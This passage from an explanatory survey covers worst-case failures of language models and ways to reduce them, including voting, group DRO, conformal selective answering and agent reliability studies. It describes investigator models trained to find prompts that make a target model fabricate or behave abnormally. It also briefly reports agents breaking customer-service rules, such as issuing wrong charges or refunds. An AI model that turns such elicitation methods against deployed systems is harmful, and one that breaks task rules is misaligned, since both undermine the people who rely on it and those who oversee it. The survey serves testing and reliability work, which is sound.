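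One of the published failures is doubtful. GPT-4o was asked to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalize each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, but a program that followed the instructions literally would have done the same, because the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog". Using one model as both tester and subject adds another problem, because it may not test its own weaknesses, or may mark its own mistakes as correct.

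### Training a model to find failures

Unlike Lu and colleagues' scientist, which explores widely, an investigator model looks for inputs that cause a particular behavior. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained such models in four stages. They first collected ordinary prompts and the target model's responses, then trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. Next, they had it propose several prompts for each response and reinforced those that worked better. Finally, they repeated the training with a penalty for approaches it had already found, so that it would look for new ones.

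The main reward for a prompt x is the logarithm of the probability that the target model gives the response y:

reward = log P(y | x)

A prompt that raises this probability from one in a million to one in ten raises the reward from −13.8 to −2.3. The investigator therefore learns from prompts that come closer to causing the behavior, even if a few sampled answers to each would show no failure. In forecasting terms, it searches for the input with the highest elicitation probability.

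The target can also be a description of a response rather than its exact wording. For example, the investigator might look for a question that leads a model to answer that veins look blue because their blood lacks oxygen. A second model checks whether the response fits the description.

Li and colleagues report an 85% success rate at getting models to make things up, and over 80% for a range of abnormal behaviors taken from a psychology manual. These rates measure how good the investigator is at finding failures, not how often users would see them. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The prompts also need checking, because one that tells a model to repeat a false sentence will count as a success without showing that the model believes it. Newer investigators, such as the one built on Claude Haiku 4.5 in *AuditBench* (2026), can use tools and run several tests before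 reaching a conclusion.

### Proving that there is nothing worse

If a set of inputs is small enough, a tester can try them all. With the number ranges that Mondorf and colleagues give, the shrimp template has 2,096 valid combinations of numbers. A tester could fix the name and food, use greedy decoding, and run a model on every combination. If the model got them all right, that would prove that no combination in the set makes it fail, apart from failures caused by small instabilities in the computing systems. The result wouldn't cover other wordings.

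Most sets of inputs are far too large to check one by one. If a model has to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million possible inputs. With ten numbers, there are more than a billion billion. A proof for a set this large has to cover many inputs at once.

Certified robustness methods prove that no small change to a given input can alter the model's output. Suppose a classifier computes the score 2x − y, where x and y are the brightness of two pixels, and labels a picture a cat when the score is positive. If a picture scores 0.5 and each pixel changes by at most 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the label stays the same. Researchers have produced such proofs mainly for image classifiers and small changes to pixels. The methods are harder to apply to language, because a rewording can change most of the tokens while keeping the meaning.

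Compact proofs use an explanation of how a model works to guarantee a minimum accuracy over all the inputs to a task. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that calculates this guarantee from the model's parameters and the explanation. The program assumes the worst about any part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover, so a more accurate explanation gives a higher guarantee. An incomplete explanation can lower the guarantee but can't make it false. With a guarantee of 95%, the model could still fail on up to 5% of inputs.

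Gross and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using models that find the largest of several numbers. The models were transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but they had only one layer and lacked some standard components. They found that understanding a model better led to shorter proofs. Leading language models have many layers and vastly more parameters.

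Worst-case proofs are harder for larger models because small unexplained effects add up. Suppose the part of a model that researchers understand favors the right answer by 1 point, and each unexplained part can shift the result by up to 0.15 either way. With six unexplained parts, the worst possible shift is 0.9, so the right answer is certain to win. With ten, it is 1.5, and the proof fails. But if each of the ten parts shifted the result by exactly 0.15 in a random direction, the wrong answer would win only about 1% of the time, so the model could be very accurate even though nobody could prove it this way. A similar problem arises in certifying deep networks, since uncertainty that doubled at every layer would be about a million times larger after 20 layers.

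A proof also needs an exact definition of a correct answer, which is easy to write for finding the largest of ten numbers but not for giving good advice about a wedding. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace the most pessimistic assumptions with estimates of how errors typically combine. That might make the method practical for larger models, but the result would no longer rule out a worse case.

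## What makes worst-case failures rarer?

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model has no inputs left that make it fail, so developers try to make failures less common. They can train the model further, or they can change the system around it so that fewer of its errors reach people. Which of these works depends largely on whether the model fails at random or consistently on particular kinds of input.

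### Training on known weak spots

Developers can fix a weak spot by adding more training data like it, but the fix may not extend to similar questions. For example, a model might tell people who want to wash their cars to walk to the car wash. If a developer trains it on that question with the right answer, it will probably get that question right, but it may still tell people who need new tires to walk to the tire shop.

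One way to reach further is to turn each failure into several kinds of new example. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) has a language model write four kinds, which might look like this for the car wash.

| Kind of example | Purpose | Possible question: walk or drive? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Needs the same reasoning | To have new tires put on my car |
| Negative | Looks similar, but the repair shouldn't apply | To the café beside the car wash |
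| Boundary | One changed condition reverses the answer | To the car wash, to pay last week's bill |
| Stress | Adds distractions to the same problem | To wash my car, on a sunny day when I need the exercise |

The negative and boundary examples keep the model from learning to answer "drive" every time. Li and colleagues' paired questions detect this kind of overcorrection.

Evidence is mixed on whether fixing a failure also fixes variants of it. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) tried to fix failures that appeared when a question was reworded without changing its meaning, and even its best method left nearly nine in ten unfixed. Retraining only the layers that seemed responsible fixed 11.3% of Llama-3's failures. Adding a correction to the models' internal values fixed 12.2% for Llama-3, 7.2% for Qwen and 5.2% for Mistral. Editing Qwen's parameters directly made things slightly worse, and most of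 the edited samples produced malformed output. These are light repairs, and fuller training might do better.

A repair can also cause a new failure. In *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025), a programming model wrote "script" where it should have written "job". Two repair methods fixed that error but made the model wrongly write "job" earlier in the same command.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, got more encouraging results by selecting training text based on a model's failures. They trained a model with reinforcement learning and looked for short phrases that recurred in its wrong answers. Then they took passages containing those phrases from a public pretraining collection, trained the original model on 35 million tokens of them, and repeated the reinforcement learning. A control model got the same amount of text, retrieved with neutral phrases such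 as "step 1". The table compares answers containing each phrase from models trained with and without the extra text.

| Phrase in the answer | Correct without the extra text | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| "the inverse of A" (Qwen3-4B) | 0% of 56 | 49.9% of 2,219 |
| "use Coulomb's" (Qwen3-1.7B) | 0% of 212 | 22.6% of 997 |
| "Let's recheck" (OLMo2-1B) | 5.6% of 591 | 6.3% of 2,166 |
| Failure phrases not used to retrieve text (Qwen3-4B) | 18.2% of 12,328 | 36.6% of 15,890 |

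The last row is the best sign that the repair also worked on phrases it wasn't built on. But the repaired model used "the inverse of A" about 40 times as often, so the two columns cover different sets of answers, and some of the improvement may come from easier questions.

The repair helped much more with missing skills than with bad habits. After "Let's recheck", the small OLMo model usually repeated itself, and adding more text with such phrases barely helped. A shortage of data doesn't explain that failure, because the phrases used to retrieve text for this model matched a median of 57,000 documents each. The phrases associated with its most accurate answers, such as "pizza is cut into", matched about 950.

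Overall accuracy rose less. The targeted text beat the control in 10 of 11 settings, and the gain was 2.0 points on grade-school mathematics when Wang and Chen added the text early in training. Most of the results come from single runs, and repeated runs varied by about a point. Text chosen for OLMo2-1B's failures also improved Qwen3-4B by 1.9 points on a mixture of tasks, which suggests the two models share some weaknesses.

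Training a model on one task can help or harm its performance on others, depending on the training method. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), training a model to copy worked answers to one task improved that task by 4.0% on average and lowered the others by 5.1%. Reinforcement learning improved the target task by 6.8% and the others by 2.3%. Anyone who fixes a weakness with worked answers should therefore retest the tasks the model could already do.

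A fair test of a repair uses variants that the developer kept out of training. When a new model gets the car-wash question right, outsiders can't tell whether it learned the general rule or just the famous example. Private questions, like most of those in Humanity's First Exam, help distinguish the two.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a group that makes up 5% of the data has little influence on the result. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

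minimize over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the average loss on group g. Suppose training could produce either of two models, and the loss is the error rate.

| | Common group (95% of data) | Rare group (5%) | Average error | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | 40% |
| Second model | 5% | 10% | 5.25% | 10% |

Ordinary training would select the first model, and group DRO would select the second. The second model makes about a third more errors overall, but it gives people in the rare group a wrong answer a quarter as often.

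The training software gives each group a weight and keeps raising the weights of groups with high losses. One way is to multiply each weight by e^(loss) and then rescale the weights to add up to one. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 1.1, their new weights are 27% and 73%. The second group's loss then counts more in the next training step.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on image classifiers and BERT. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training pictures were in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 pictures showed a waterbird on land. A classifier could therefore do well on average by relying on the background. With ordinary training, it classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly overall but only 60.0% in its worst group.

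At first, group DRO made no difference on a second task, recognizing hair color, where both methods got 41.1% in the worst group. A large network can fit every training example perfectly, which leaves almost no training loss in any group for group DRO's weights to act on. Group DRO worked well once Sagawa and colleagues kept the networks from fitting the data perfectly, by stopping training early or penalizing large parameters. These are the results after they tuned both methods.

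| Task | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 63.7% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Blond or dark hair | 47.8% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Simply showing the network each group equally often came close on the two image tasks, with 88.0% and 83.3% accuracy in the worst group. On the sentence task it did worse than ordinary training, at 64.8%, apparently because it gave the rarest group too much weight and the others too little.

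Researchers have recently adapted the idea to reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO gives no training signal when all the sampled answers score the same, so the training loss can be the same for a task the model always fails as for one it always solves. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets the weights by the actual rewards instead of the loss.

Counting only the worst task caused another problem, because that task took nearly all the weight until another fell behind, and a number puzzle called Countdown got almost no training after the first steps. Ramesh and colleagues therefore also considered how quickly the model was improving on each task, and filled each batch so that problems with no training signal didn't distort the tasks' intended shares. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the worst task rose by 16 to 28 percentage points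 over standard GRPO and by 6 points over a stronger method, while average accuracy stayed competitive.

Both of these methods need someone to define the groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead groups problems automatically by how often the model has recently solved each one. In a small study on mathematics problems, accuracy in the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%, compared with 37.7% for a version with predefined groups. The larger experiments report averages, such as a rise in pass@8 from 56.3% to 63.7% for a four-billion-parameter model, so they provide little evidence about the worst case.

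Even a perfect worst-group method protects only group averages. A group of 1,000 questions with 99% accuracy can still contain ten questions that the model gets wrong every time.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training goes down to single inputs. For each training example, it searches for a small change that makes the model do badly, then trains the model on the changed version:

minimize over θ: average over x of [max over x′ in S(x) of loss(θ, x′)]

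S(x) is the set of allowed changes to the example x. For a picture, it might contain every change that alters no pixel by more than 1%. For a mathematics problem, it might contain other names, numbers and irrelevant details, and a search like Mondorf and colleagues' could look for the hardest combination.

The search takes a lot of compute, since trying ten variants of every example adds at least ten runs of the model to each training step. Accuracy on ordinary inputs can also fall, as it usually does for image classifiers trained to withstand small changes to pixels. And the model may still fail on kinds of change that the search didn't cover. Making S(x) very large isn't a good solution, because training may then focus on implausible cases. Sagawa and colleagues give this as a reason for using a few realistic groups instead.

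With language, the change may also alter the right answer, as many of the supposedly irrelevant details in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* apparently did. Training a model to ignore such details would teach it to ignore information that matters.

### Voting repairs slips and entrenches weak spots

Voting leaves the model as it is and asks it the same question several times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least two of three are right is

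p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For Model A, with p = 0.9, the probability that at least two of three independent attempts are correct is 0.729 + 0.243, or 97.2%. At p = 0.4 it is 0.064 + 0.288, or 35.2%, which is below the 40% for a single attempt.

| One attempt | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

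Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 40% of the time on the other half. Taking a majority vote over three attempts raises its average success rate only from 65% to 66.2%, but widens the gap between the two halves from 50 points to 62. On the weaker half, voting takes three times as much compute and lowers the success rate from 40% to 35.2%.

Voting does badly in the 40% case because we assumed that the wrong attempts all give the same answer. If they were spread over ten different answers with a 6% chance each, the right answer would still be the most common, and a large enough vote would find it. Voting works when no single wrong answer is more likely than the right one, but at a fixed weak spot, one usually is.

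### Asking other models, or a tool

Different models share many of the same weak spots. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, which the study presents as evidence that the group "knows" the answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

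Other studies found similar overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer, especially when both were accurate. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models missed. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same one of nine wrong answers. Agreement that strong could mean the answer key is wrong for those questions.

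A second model that checks the first is also less useful if the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the first model is right 90% of the time, and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of right answers. If the checker catches 80% of the wrong answers, only 2.3% of the answers it accepts will be wrong. If it shares the first model's weaknesses and catches just 20%, 8.6% will be wrong, compared with 10% with no checker. Having the models debate doesn't necessarily help, because messages in a debate can be persuasive and confidently wrong, as *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) points out.

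A tool such as a calculator or the Lean proof checker doesn't share these weak spots, so it can catch a mistake that every model makes. But it can only check what it receives. If the model copies the neon sign wrongly, a short program that reliably picks out the third letter of each word will return letters from the wrong text.

### A million steps without an error

Voting is most powerful when a long task can be split into small steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more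 disks.

Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate run of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. Each run received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position. For every step, the system kept sampling until one answer was ahead of all others by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with one wrong answer, it wins with probability

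1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and the chance of finishing without an error is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. The formula gives these results for 1,048,575 steps.

| Accuracy on one step | Lead required (k) | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 2 | 35% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 99.9% |
| 99% | 3 | 34% |
| 99% | 4 | 98.9% |
| 90% | 8 | 97.6% |

Each extra vote in the lead multiplies the odds against a mistake, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

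They also discarded any response that was too long or had the wrong format, instead of trying to repair it. Responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The filter mattered more for preventing repeated mistakes than for raising average accuracy. Without it, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected by chance. Even with it, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

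The puzzle suited the method unusually well. People had already worked out the strategy and how to divide the task. Every step was about equally hard and had one right answer, so the software could count votes by exact match. The current position contained all the information the next run needed. The researchers could measure the error rate beforehand on 10,000 sample steps, and two separate runs over those steps never failed on the same one.

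If the model had usually given the same wrong answer on even one step, the whole task would probably have failed. With a 40% chance of the right answer on that step and a 60% chance of one particular wrong answer, voting until one answer led by three would have lowered the chance of getting the step right to 23%, so the whole task could have succeeded at most 23% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes to avoid such repeated errors. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle and that some tasks may be hard to split this way.

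### Answering only some questions

A system can also avoid errors by passing some questions to a person. In selective answering, it gives each answer a confidence score and accepts only answers that score above a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk as the average loss on those questions. A stricter threshold can reduce selective risk, but it also reduces coverage.

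Agreement between repeated attempts is one possible score. Suppose a system answers only when three attempts agree. If each attempt has a 90% chance of being right, the system answers 73% of the time, and 0.14% of those answers are wrong. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right and the wrong attempts all agree, it answers 28% of the time, and 77% of those answers are wrong. Checking for disagreement therefore detects random slips well but often misses consistent errors.

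Conformal risk control is a way to choose the threshold so that the expected loss stays below a limit α. It uses n held-out questions with known answers. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or a refusal, the rule is to use the loosest threshold for which

(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Suppose a company has 999 held-out questions and wants at most 2% of future questions to get a wrong answer. The rule allows 19 wrong answers. The company sorts the answers from most to least confident and sets the threshold just before the 20th wrong one. If 800 answers are above the threshold, the system will answer about 80% of future questions and decline the rest. The rule adds 1 to the number of wrong answers because the next question might also get a wrong answer.

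The 2% in this example is a share of all questions. Among the questions the system answers, the error rate is 19 out of 800, or 2.4%. Limiting that rate takes a different method, partly because it can rise as the threshold gets stricter, and conformal risk control requires a loss that never does. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, which keeps the error rate among answered questions below a limit with high probability. Conformal risk control limits only the expected loss, so an unlucky set of held-out questions can still produce a threshold that is too loose.

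The guarantee also requires exchangeable data, meaning the held-out questions and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order. This condition fails if customers start asking about a new product, or if someone looks for questions that get past the threshold. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out data but claims no such guarantee under distribution shift. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) explains that strict control is generally impossible when an adversary can influence the questions and feedback. It instead aims to make excess errors a shrinking share of the total over time.

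A guarantee on average doesn't protect each group either. Suppose 90% of questions are in English and 10% are in Welsh. If the system gets 1% of the English questions and 11% of the Welsh ones wrong, the overall error rate is 0.9% + 1.1%, which meets the 2% limit exactly. The company could set a separate threshold for Welsh, but it would need enough held-out Welsh questions. With fewer than 49, the rule wouldn't allow the system to answer any Welsh questions, because (0 + 1)/(n + 1) would be above 2%.

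There is also a minimum price for reliability. If a model's error rate is μ and the limit on errors among its accepted answers is α, even a perfect filter has to refuse a share of at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits this result to Kotte. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies a version of it to a 72-billion-parameter model that had to find names in text. With an average loss of 0.24 and a limit of 0.10, the model had to refuse at least 15.6% of cases. For a smaller model with a loss of 0.42, the minimum was 35.6%.

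Real scores are imperfect, so systems refuse more cases than they would with a perfect score. In tests on models that interpret images, *IntroConformal* (2026) kept errors below the guaranteed level with both of its scores, but with one of them it often had to refuse a large share of the cases. Any score works worst where the model performs badly but is confident, as Bhatia's puzzle model was about its first wrong moves.

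### Are agents becoming more reliable?

Agents need to be reliable as well as accurate, because a mistake can delete a file or send money to the wrong person. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and customer service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times, then again with reworded instructions, altered data formats, and tools that sometimes failed.

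One of their 12 measures is the consistency of outcomes. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and then average the results. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. A task the agent always fails also scores 1, so the measure has to be read alongside accuracy. It distinguishes Model B, which fails repeatedly on the same tasks, from Model A, which fails at random.

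All the models, including the newest, produced inconsistent outcomes. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but merely rephrasing the instructions made many of them do worse. Recent models' confidence estimates matched their average success more closely than those of earlier models. On GAIA, however, the estimates were no better than before at separating successes from failures, which selective answering requires.

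Rabanser and colleagues conclude that overall reliability improved only slightly in 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. That conclusion depends partly on their overall score, which includes whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order each time. Many users won't care about that. They also tested only one agent setup per benchmark, and used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, because the other 24 contained errors.

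Safety is left out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. The newest models broke the rules of the customer service tasks much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic. It recommends examining everything an agent does during a task as well as the final result.

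Rare, severe failures can cost more than frequent, minor ones. If an agent makes a $2 mistake on one task in ten, the mistakes cost an average of 20 cents per task. If it also destroys a million-dollar database once in 10,000 tasks, that adds an average of $100 per task. Backups, spending limits and a person's approval before irreversible actions could remove most of that $100 without making the model more accurate.

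Rabanser and colleagues recommend setting stricter requirements for agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful when a programmer reviews its code but unacceptable when its output takes effect immediately. They also suggest that organizations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work.

### Which measure for which failure?

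| Kind of failure | What helps | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Voting, and splitting long tasks into steps | A step on which one wrong answer is more likely than the right one |
| A known weak spot | Targeted data, a suitable tool, or a person | Repairs that reach only the published example |
| Poor results for a known group | Group DRO, or a separate threshold for the group | Too few examples from the group |
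| Sensitivity to small changes | Adversarial training | Changes that the search didn't try |
| Errors made with low confidence | Selective answering | Distribution shift |
| Rare but very costly actions | Restricted permissions, backups and human approval | Slower work, and reviewers who approve too readily |

Errors are hardest to catch when the model is confident and nobody has found the weak spot. Repeated attempts will give the same wrong answer, the confidence score will be high, and other models may make the same mistake. An independent tool can still catch the error if the answer can be checked, as a proof or a sum can. With the car-wash question, the customer might not notice the error until they arrive without a car.
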